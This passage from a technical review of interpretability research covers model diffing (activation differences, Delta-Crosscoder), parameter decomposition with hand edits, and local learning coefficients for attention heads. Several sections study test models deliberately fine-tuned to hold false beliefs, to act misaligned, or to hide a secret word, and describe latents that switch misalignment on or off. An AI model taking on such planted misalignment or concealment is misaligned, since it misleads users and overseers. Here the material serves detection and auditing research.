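| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Best agent without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did much better than the baseline agent, even though the baseline could send ten times as many prompts. But a grade of 2 requires only the broad topic. For a model with false beliefs about baking, "cake baking" was enough, without any of the false claims. The agent with activation differences reached a grade of 4 less than a third of the time, so it usually identified the topic but not exactly what the model had learned.

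The researchers also tested whether δ affected the model's predictions. During a run of the fine-tuned model, they replaced the part of its activations along δ with the original model's:

h_new = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Replacing activations along δ made three models with false facts worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. In Qwen and Llama it also improved predictions of unrelated text, as expected if δ reflected overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing activations along other directions did similar damage to its predictions of unrelated text. The experiment didn't measure whether removing δ would stop the models from asserting the false facts.

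### Test models that are too easy

The fine-tuning data in these test models is unusually uniform. If every document is about cake, a model can reduce its training loss by favoring cake-related content in every context, even when the input is about something else. This makes the change easy to detect on random text.

Mixing in ordinary text made the trace much weaker, even at one ordinary document for every ten about the false fact. At equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less. Fine-tuning for a whole domain left a trace of intermediate strength, and broad chat-tuning left little or none.

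The researchers warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models that have gone through ordinary post-training. The 91 percent success rate applies to test models with an artificially strong signal. A developer should expect much less from this method when studying the effects of a large, mixed training run.

### How Delta-Crosscoder succeeded ten times out of ten

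Ordinary crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning because it changes the activations only slightly. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, so it favours latents for common concepts that both models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 20 percent of the latents for shared concepts and made the rest account for the difference between the models. They did this by adding the term

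‖(h_fine-tuned − h_original) − Σ f(c − b)‖²

to the training objective, where the sum covers only the non-shared latents and c is now the fine-tuned model's vector. They also included answers written by both models in the training text, which makes differences in behaviour more prominent.

The researchers tried the method on ten models of the same four types. For each, they selected the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms, compared with 1,000 candidates in the persona study. They steered with these latents and examined the texts that activated them most. They counted a test model as a success if they judged from these checks, without a numerical threshold, that a latent was relevant to the fine-tuned behaviour.

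By this count, Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder that also sets aside shared latents, but lacks the new training term, succeeded on six. Of the two BatchTopK versions, one succeeded on four. For the other, the paper gives a total of four in one place but lists five successes in another.

The standard for success was fairly generous. Steering the cat-loving model had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the original model with the same latent made it express affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Steering the model that hid the word "gold" produced riddles and refusals but never the word itself. In both cases, the texts that most strongly activated the latents pointed to the right subject. This made the latents useful clues, but the evidence that they controlled the specific behaviour was weaker.

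Three of the four models that the second-best method missed were misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and the fourth was a Llama model with false beliefs about baking. The gap of ten to six is therefore less informative than it would be if the ten test models were unrelated.

Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama. On their relative norm scale, where 0.5 again means equal lengths, all values fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. This rules out one kind of false alarm, but the test is easy because identical models produce identical activations. Comparing a model with a harmless fine-tune of it would show whether the method can distinguish a worrying change from an ordinary one.

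### Latents against the undivided difference

Kassem and colleagues also compared their latents with the average activation difference. They showed GPT-5.2 the five texts that most strongly activated a latent, along with two steered answers, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. They then compared the grades for its answers with the best grades reported for the activation-difference agent. The two methods received similar grades on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both received perfect grades on the word game. The activation-difference agent did better on subliminal learning.

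The conditions differed in ways that could favour either method. The activation-difference agent could question the models, while GPT-5.2 only saw a fixed set of results. But Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data when they trained the crosscoder, whereas the activation-difference method used only random web text. If the texts that activated a latent came from the fine-tuning data, GPT-5.2 may have been reading some of the examples it was supposed to infer. Kassem and colleagues found similar latents in two settings without the fine-tuning data, but they checked the latents and their steering effects, not GPT-5.2's grades.

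There is no good evidence that splitting the activation difference into latents describes a narrow fine-tune better than leaving it whole. Latents could still be better for finding causes, because a researcher can adjust them separately. Kassem and colleagues found one latent in the misaligned models that affected misalignment and another that affected refusals. Raising the misalignment latent made the original models misaligned, and lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, though the effect was weaker.

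### Results by job

| Job | Best-supported approach | Kind of fine-tune | Did the test measure cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Average activation difference, compared with prompting alone | Narrow, with uniform data | No |
| Describing it from answers | No clear winner | Two narrow fine-tunes and a Gemini revision | No |
| Describing it from activations | Roughly a tie between latents and the average difference | Narrow | No |
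| Showing what causes it | Latents, with no direct comparison against the average difference | Narrow, and chat-tuning for BatchTopK crosscoders | Yes, by intervention |

The first row is partly an inference, since the agents knew that fine-tuning had taken place and only had to identify it.

A fair causal comparison would remove δ from a misaligned model, separately suppress the best latent in the same model, and measure how much each edit reduces misalignment and how much it disturbs other behaviour. Layer swaps could provide an upper limit by showing how much of the change depends on that layer's activations.

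### Rebuilding a change from its parts

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a component account of a broader change by trying to recreate it. They studied "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a small SAE, with 5 to 15 latents, on the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning. Each latent stands for a kind of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
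2. For each kind of step, find a vector that makes the base model take it.
3. Let the base model solve problems. Wherever the two models would write different tokens, use the thinking model's most active latent to choose which vector to add.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between the base and thinking models this hybrid recovered. On three sets of mathematics problems, it recovered an average of about 76 percent for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The average was only 11 percent for four distilled models, which learn from reasoning written by another model. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new steps. The two groups also came from different developers, so the training method may not explain the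 whole difference.

The thinking model runs throughout and determines which vector is applied and when, so the 76 percent reflects its guidance as well as the vectors. The vectors were also optimised to reproduce the thinking model's tokens. Their success doesn't prove that training used the same mechanism, because optimised edits at random attention heads could also make a model more truthful. However, the poor results for distilled models show that optimisation alone isn't enough for the method to succeed.

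## Splitting the weights of a small language model

Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders split a model's activations, but training changes its weights, and the activations only reflect that change. Sun and colleagues worked on the weights directly by transplanting them between models. However, they moved whole heads and neurons, and a mechanism may occupy part of a head or spread over several. Parameter decomposition instead tries to learn the boundaries between mechanisms from the network itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

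### Four requirements

The method looks for components that meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the network's original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any given input.
3. Removing the ones it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

The words "in any combination" make the third requirement much stricter. If two components' effects cancel, removing both at once leaves the output unchanged, and a researcher who tested only that would conclude that the network needs neither. Removing just one changes the output, so both count as needed under the third requirement.

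This requirement also rules out decompositions that are only lookup tables. For every training text, one could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, then add a final component to make the sum correct. Each text would then need only one component, but the decomposition would have no connection to how the network works. It would fail the third requirement because switching on several of the invented components at once would ruin the output.

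In current versions, the basic unit is a rank-one piece of a weight matrix, called a subcomponent:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, each subcomponent adds (vᵀx)u to the output, much like a ROME edit. The vector v is its read direction and u is its write direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for overlapping mechanisms. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the matrix. Subcomponents from several matrices can be grouped into a larger component, but Bushnaq and colleagues seldom found this necessary.

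### From attributions to random ablations

The earliest method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, dates from January 2025. Each component had as many numbers as the entire network, so a thousand components took a thousand times the memory. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered on an input, and kept only the top k. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that gradient estimates are often poor and that the method found the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a narrow range of settings. It adds that k had to be chosen in advance, which nobody would know how to do for a real model.

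Their stochastic method, from June 2025, replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. It also replaced the gradient estimates with an auxiliary network that learns to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, from 0 (unneeded on this input) to 1 (indispensable). During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier work, and in two harder ones that had defeated the attribution-based method in practice.

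### What random ablations miss

Random masks test typical combinations of ablations, but the third requirement covers all combinations. Suppose the importance network marks 1,000 subcomponents as unneeded, but half of them raise a logit by 0.01 each and the other half lower it by 0.01 each. Under random masks, these effects largely cancel, so the logit typically shifts by about 0.09. Removing only the 500 that lower the logit raises it by 5. Random sampling would practically never produce that combination, so the decomposition would pass the random-mask test.

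The adversarial method, released in May 2026, therefore searches for harmful combinations. It adjusts the r's by gradient ascent to make the masked network's output as different as possible from the original's. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without this step, such a search could find ablations that made the reconstruction worse than random.

But an unrestricted search would be too strict. If many mechanisms share the same dimensions, the idle ones contribute a little noise on every input. A search that chooses masks separately for each input could keep all the noise that pushes in one direction and remove the rest, as in the example above. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore test a finished decomposition with the same set of r's for every text in a batch, so the search has to find flaws that affect many texts.

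The full method minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

1. Adversarial reconstruction is the KL divergence between the original output and the output under the worst masks the search has found.
2. Stochastic reconstruction is the same divergence under random masks. It keeps training from stalling early on or neglecting ordinary ablations.
3. Importance minimality is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and text positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the penalty gradually becomes more like a count of the subcomponents in use.
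4. Frequency minimality adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are needed often.
5. The last loss is the average squared entry of Δ, which keeps the leftover small.

The frequency penalty discourages a single rank-one piece from combining two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely needed together. If such a piece is needed at 100 positions, its importance loss is 100. Splitting it into two pieces, each needed at 50 positions, leaves the total at 100, so the importance loss alone doesn't favor the split. The frequency penalty for a piece needed at s positions is s × log₂(1 + s), which gives 666 for the combined piece and a total of 567 for the two separate ones.

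### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's attention modules and MLPs. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use when training ended. On average, 205 of those 9,972, or about 2 percent, had an importance above zero at a given position in a text.

The table shows the model's loss when predicting the next token (lower is better). The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

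| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The same result looks very different in the two columns. Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance raises the loss by just 0.23, but the original model had already reached the resulting loss after 12 percent of its training.

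The results under adversarial ablation depend on how long the search runs:

| Search steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **KL divergence from the original** | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277). After 160 steps, ablating the supposedly unneeded subcomponents makes the model far worse than that. The third requirement therefore holds approximately under a short search but not under a long one.

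Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, though not complete robustness, and have no firm rule for how much is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the ablations people are likely to perform. That standard is reasonable for someone planning an edit, but it makes a robustness score hard to interpret without the number of search steps.

### Comparison with transcoders

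The main alternative in their experiments was the transcoder, a small network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few latents from a large dictionary. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to several layers. Unlike subcomponents, a transcoder's latents are not pieces of the original weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. Their method did better than both kinds of transcoder, whether they counted active units per matrix, active units per MLP or active parameters. But the comparison measured the model's final output, which they had trained the subcomponents to reproduce, while they had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations.

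Training the transcoders on the final output too removed the advantage. The transcoders then had a different problem, which depended on their inputs. Each transcoder received the original model's activations in one version of the test, and activations containing the errors of earlier transcoders in the other.

| Trained on | Rise in loss, tested the same way | Rise in loss, tested the other way |
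|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, original activations | As low as 0.18 | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, activations with errors | As low as 0.32 | About 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Subcomponents | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The subcomponents were trained with only one procedure, and their range of scores covers both tests. The transcoders trained on activations with errors had apparently learned to compensate for each other, so their good scores don't show that each one imitates its own MLP. The subcomponents are the better choice for a researcher who wants to edit one part without changing the others, even though the best transcoders reconstruct the output more accurately under matched conditions.

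Bushnaq and colleagues also had a language model pick out the text that didn't belong among texts that activated a unit. On this test, subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This is weak evidence that the subcomponents are real mechanisms, since latents from random networks can also get good interpretability scores.

### Feature splitting and random seeds

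As a dictionary of latents grows, training often replaces a broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. The number of latents then depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network. Parameter decomposition should avoid feature splitting, because the narrow pieces would interfere with each other whenever the masks left several of them on.

To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 9,972. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

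They also counted how many units in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, where a close match means a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. This was true of 57.0 percent of units in per-layer transcoders and 2.7 percent of subcomponents. This comparison is less convincing, because subcomponents from different runs resemble each other so little that many may have no close match. The next table gives the average similarity between each unit and its best match in a run with a different random seed.

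| Units compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents, write direction u | 0.48 |
| Subcomponents, read direction v | 0.52 |
| Subcomponents before training, u and v | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 |

The number of subcomponents therefore varies much less between runs than the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. It does matter to someone who wants to identify which subcomponent caused a change in behaviour, because a second run might give a different answer.

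### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition can split attention modules as well as MLPs. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. With the query and key matrices split into subcomponents, the score becomes a sum over pairs. Apart from scaling, the pair q and k contributes

(v_qᵀx) × (u_qᵀR u_k) × (v_kᵀy)

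where x and y are the activations at the current and earlier tokens, and R depends on the distance between them. The middle factor differs from head to head, so one pair can affect several heads at once.

In layer 1 (counting from zero), Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. A researcher who treated heads as the smallest units would probably have credited this behaviour to head 1, which looks like a typical previous-token head because it puts about 60 percent of its attention on the previous token.

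Subcomponents span all the heads in a layer by construction, so spread-out weights are little evidence of a shared mechanism. The ablation is better evidence because it changed what several heads did.

Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and the query subcomponent has to combine with one of them, an interaction that appears directly in the formula as a product. Together they form a fairly crude detector, since "is" sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

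### A circuit for "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the subcomponents behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues optimised the importances again for this one token. They did this once with masks set equal to the importances and once with random and adversarial masks.

| Circuit | Masks equal to importances | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
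|---|---|---|---|
| **6 subcomponents** | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| **150 subcomponents** | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The small circuit has two pathways. The first uses attention in the last layer to carry the subject's gender (female) from "princess" to "lost". The second detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. The same six subcomponents also predict "her" after "The lady lost". Ablating the final subcomponent of the first pathway in the intact model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

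The six-subcomponent circuit is easy to understand, and it gives "her" a higher probability than the whole model does. A cruder circuit for name completion also scored higher than it should have, because it left out heads that lowered the right name's logit. The six-subcomponent circuit leaves out some subcomponents that favour other words. Its subcomponents can produce "her" when all the others are turned off, but they don't account for how the whole model divides probability between "her" and the alternatives. Even the 150-subcomponent circuit is incomplete, since four steps of adversarial search lower the probability from 1.000 to 0.443.

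Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Their argument is strongest when a researcher claims that everything outside a circuit is irrelevant. A researcher who claims only that a circuit is sufficient doesn't need it to survive adversarial masks.

### Editing the emoticon predictor by hand

If a researcher knows what a subcomponent does, they should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". Always predicting "o" after a colon wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin an emoticon.

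In the second matrix of layer 2's MLP, they found six subcomponents that were active on the first character of an emoticon but rarely elsewhere. They chose one, kept its read direction v, and replaced its write direction u:

new u = −α × (direction that raises the logit of "o", scaled to length 1)

The minus sign is there because vᵀx is negative when this subcomponent detects an emoticon. If vᵀx is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds (−2) × (−3) = 6 units of the "o" direction. When vᵀx is close to zero, the subcomponent adds almost nothing. The edit required no training and, as predicted, raised the probability of "o" after an emoticon's eyes.

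Bushnaq and colleagues measured side effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models, on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible.

| Compared with the hand edit | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects on text in general |
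|---|---|---|
| LoRA trained on 10 examples | Better | Worse |
| LoRA trained on 947 examples | Better | Better |

Goodfire, where the core researchers work, says in its *Paper Summary* that the side effects are about as low as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap. In the full paper, the researchers say they picked this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. They also suggest that some of the side effects arise because the altered signal passes through another layer before reaching the output.

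The scoring may favour the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues measured success only where the chosen subcomponent was active, so an emoticon it missed didn't count as a failure. When they measured side effects on general text, they excluded every position where the subcomponent was causally important, so a false detection there wouldn't count.

The edit also tests only half of the subcomponent. It shows that v detects emoticons fairly selectively, but it discards u, which determined what the subcomponent originally contributed. Any good emoticon detector, such as an SAE latent, might have allowed a similar edit, but the experiment didn't test one for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that a known component can be used to produce a predicted change, but not that this subcomponent drove the model's original emoticon predictions.

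### Decomposing only the relevant parts

Decomposing a whole model is wasteful for someone interested in one behaviour. In 2025, Christensen and Riggs ran the stochastic method on isolated prompts, in work that included a single layer of GPT-2 small. However, a few prompts use only some of the directions in a model's activations, so the resulting subcomponents can be arbitrary in every other direction. Ablating them may therefore have unpredictable effects on other text.

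*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) addressed this by training on two streams of text. On the target text, adversarial masks can remove Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it, while on ordinary text Δ always stays in place. The importance penalty covers both streams but doesn't apply to Δ, which pushes any mechanism needed only for ordinary text into Δ.

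After testing the method on toy networks and two short prompts, they applied it to CSS, a language for styling web pages, in the same four-layer model. This decomposition used about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model consisting only of these had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original on CSS, compared with 2 or more on every other language tested. Ablating CSS-specific subcomponents damaged the model's CSS predictions and left its predictions for the other languages nearly unchanged.

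Vigouroux and Sharkey's better test of a driver used a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the usual abbreviations for two Python libraries. Ablating the subcomponents specific to these prompts erased both completions, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they decomposed the model on the two prompts alone, without ordinary text, ablating the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects.

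They then chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in natural code. On most other tokens the divergence was below 0.1, even where the original model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. These were the only two pairs they tried, and training had not optimised for swaps. Unlike the emoticon edit, the swap reuses the subcomponents' original write directions, so it tests both u and v.

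The subcomponents still depend on the researcher's choice of text. In the four-layer model, the targeted decomposition of these two prompts found 77 subcomponents, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on the same prompts. The counts differ partly because the targeted method can merge mechanisms that always act together on the target text. Neither number measures how many mechanisms the model uses to complete an import statement.

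Redundancy is another problem because, when two mechanisms can do the same job, the importance penalty favours keeping only one, and the other may end up in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate layers, and their method missed many of the redundant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition, though not in the 12-layer model. Someone who used such a decomposition to remove dangerous knowledge could leave a working copy behind, much as ablating GPT-2's name movers left the backup heads.

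### Cost, scale and independent evidence

The full decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. Training processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the original model was trained on, and each step required several runs of the model. The network that predicts the importances has roughly 540 million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how that network predicts importance, so the decomposition relies on a larger network that is itself not understood. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing frontier models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude.

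Large networks may also lack separable mechanisms of this kind. As with SAEs, researchers can check the result against known answers only in toy settings, and for a language model they rely on indirect tests such as ablations and edits. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs, and they concede that calling those parts its true mechanisms requires a philosophical commitment. The predicted swaps support the assumption for two memorised phrases, but most behaviours people worry about are much less specific.

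Nearly all of this evidence comes from the methods' developers. Sharkey co-wrote the papers that introduced all four methods. The only outside application described here, by Christensen and Riggs, predates the adversarial tests. The developers have released their code and report many results that count against their methods, including the failures under long adversarial searches. Independent researchers could repeat the swap experiment with pairs the developers did not choose and compare the results with those of an SAE-based edit.

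None of these experiments decomposed a change caused by fine-tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying the method to the difference in weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version. This would be better than decomposing the two models separately, because separate runs produce different subcomponents even on the same model.

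## A complexity score for the whole model and for single attention heads

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed the local learning coefficient, or LLC, as a measure of how complex a trained network is. Researchers can compute this single number for a whole network and, by nearly the same procedure, for any part of it, so they can check directly whether the scores for the parts contain information that the score for the whole network does not.

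### How fast the good weights run out

Training ideally ends at a setting of the weights, w\*, where no small change lowers the loss. Many nearby settings are almost as good. For a tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears, and halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. So λ is the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

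With a single weight a and a loss of a², the weights that keep the loss at or below ε run from −√ε to √ε. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is a⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect on the loss, the length doesn't shrink as ε shrinks, and λ is 0. A low score therefore means that many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged.

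The score measures complexity relative to a particular architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that outputs w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where w is the weight, f₁ copies the input and f₂ is a random lookup table. Copying scores 1/2 and the lookup table scores 1/16, so the table counts as simpler. They concede that the example is contrived, but it shows that a low score alone doesn't prove that a network has learned a simple algorithm.

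### Estimating the score by sampling

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead sample settings near w\*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²)

and measure how much the loss L rises on average:

estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w\*)

Here n is the number of data points, β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ controls how strongly it returns to w\*. The formula works because if the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the density of weights at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Ignoring γ, weighting this density by exp(−nβε) gives an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. For example, with nβ = 30, an average rise of 0.5 in the loss gives a score of 15.

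Each of the sampler's many small steps combines a move towards lower loss, a pull back to w\* and random noise. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices together and whose true scores can be calculated. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, but nobody knows the true score of a transformer.

### Scores for parts of a network

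*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two refinements of the score. The weight-refined score varies only one component's weights and holds the others at their trained values. The data-refined score measures the loss on different text, such as computer code. Researchers can also combine the two.

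The scores of the parts need not add up to the score of the whole. The table shows three losses with two weights, all measured at a = b = 0.

| Loss | a alone | b alone | Sum of the parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b⁴ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| a²b² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (a − b)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, a can range over a length proportional to ε^(1/2) and b over a length proportional to ε^(1/4). The area within tolerance is therefore proportional to ε^(3/4), so the two scores add together.

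In the second row, the loss stays at zero however far a moves, because b is zero, and the same is true of b. Each part scores 0. But moving both weights raises the loss, and within the square where both lie between −1 and 1, the area within tolerance is

2√ε × (2 + log(1/ε))

The power of ε is 1/2, so the two weights together score 1/2 (with m = 2). Someone who scored each weight separately would conclude that neither matters. Installing one part at a time missed the joint effect of A and B in the same way.

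In the third row, the separate scores have the opposite problem and count the same constraint twice. Moving either weight alone raises the loss, but moving the other can compensate.

### Sixteen heads during training

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers, each with eight attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They computed scores at checkpoints throughout its roughly 50,000 training steps. Earlier work had divided the training into five stages. The model first learns which token tends to follow which, then learns longer sequences, forms previous-token heads, forms induction heads, and finally converges.

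| Type of head | Heads | What they do by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 | Attend to the token before |
| Current-token | 0.5 | Attends to the current token; its role is unclear |
| Induction | 1.6, 1.7 | Continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text |
| Bracket-matching | 0.7, 1.3, 1.5 | Help close brackets, quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor" |
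| Other memorising heads | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 | Complete common sequences of tokens, some with gaps |

The heads' weight-refined scores follow similar curves at first and then diverge, though heads of the same type tend to have curves of similar height and shape. In layer 1, the induction and bracket-matching heads end with low scores, while heads that have memorised many sequences end with high ones. This fits the idea that the score measures how much information it takes to describe a head. The score isn't a reliable guide to a head's importance, since the induction heads score low even though their formation defines a stage of training.

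The whole-model score changes direction at the boundaries between stages. In the main run it fell between about steps 6,500 and 8,500, but the curve can't show which heads were responsible. In some of Wang and colleagues' three further runs, the whole-model score never fell at this stage, although the scores of the memorising heads always started to fall after the second stage. Rises in other heads may have hidden the fall, but this is hard to confirm because the head scores need not add up to the whole-model score.

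Changing the text without separating the heads was also less informative. For most kinds of text, including scientific abstracts and other human languages but not code, the whole-model curve moved up or down and kept roughly the same shape.

### Checking the head types without the score

Wang and colleagues classified the heads without using the LLC. They mean-ablated each head, found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and used a program to check what kind of pattern each token completed. They identified the previous-token and induction heads by where those heads attend. An algorithm then grouped the heads by their score curves, and the groups matched these types.

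This is independent confirmation, with some weak points. The program recognised 98 percent of head 1.5's tokens as bracket-matching, but only 43 percent for head 1.3 and 23 percent for head 0.7, so the researchers also inspected examples by hand. "Memorising" was the default label for any head that didn't fit another type. Each layer had only eight curves, and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. Four grouping algorithms all separated the induction heads in layer 1, but the results in layer 0 depended more on the algorithm. Groups from the first run mostly carried over to the other three runs, with a few heads misplaced.

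A prediction about code gives stronger support. The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, had almost the same final score on ordinary text, but 1.6 scored much higher on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that 1.6 had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and special characters for 1.6 than for 1.7.

However, simpler measurements revealed much of the same structure. Throughout training, Wang and colleagues also tracked how much ablating each head raised the loss, which takes less compute. These curves distinguished several of the same types of head, and at the end of training, resampling ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC did. Ablation more clearly showed head 0.0's unusual behavior early in training, when it attended mainly to spaces, while the LLC better distinguished heads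 1.6 and 0.5. The study therefore supports measuring heads separately more strongly than it supports using the LLC to do so.

### Sensitivity to the sampler's settings

According to Lau and colleagues, the size of the sampler's steps matters most. Steps that are too small can make the estimate too low, and steps that are too large can make it too high or crash the calculation. Stopping the sampler too early also lowers the estimate. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than w\*, the estimate can be negative, although a true score never is.

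Lau and colleagues advise discarding the samples drawn before the loss stops rising, to avoid underestimates, and in their linear networks they kept only the last 10 percent. Wang and colleagues took 200 samples in each of four runs of the sampler and discarded none. They also used γ = 200, compared with 1 in Lau and colleagues' linear networks.

A calculation for one weight shows why γ matters. If the loss is kx²/2, the true score is 1/2 for any positive k, but the estimator gives

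½ × nβk / (nβk + γ)

With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, this is 0.47 when k = 100 and only 0.07 when k = 1. The estimator therefore mostly counts steep directions, and γ determines how steep a direction has to be to count, so two heads with the same true score could have different estimates.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the values, and claim only that the order of the heads is probably right. The theory also assumes that w\* is a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through training. The timing of a stage may also depend on the settings. For some kinds of text, the whole-model score fell between steps 5,500 and 8,000 instead of between 6,500 and 8,500, and Wang and colleagues suspect this was because they had raised nβ from 23 to 30.

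*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume that needs far fewer samples. The measure can use the change in the network's outputs instead of the loss, so it doesn't require a minimum or a γ term.

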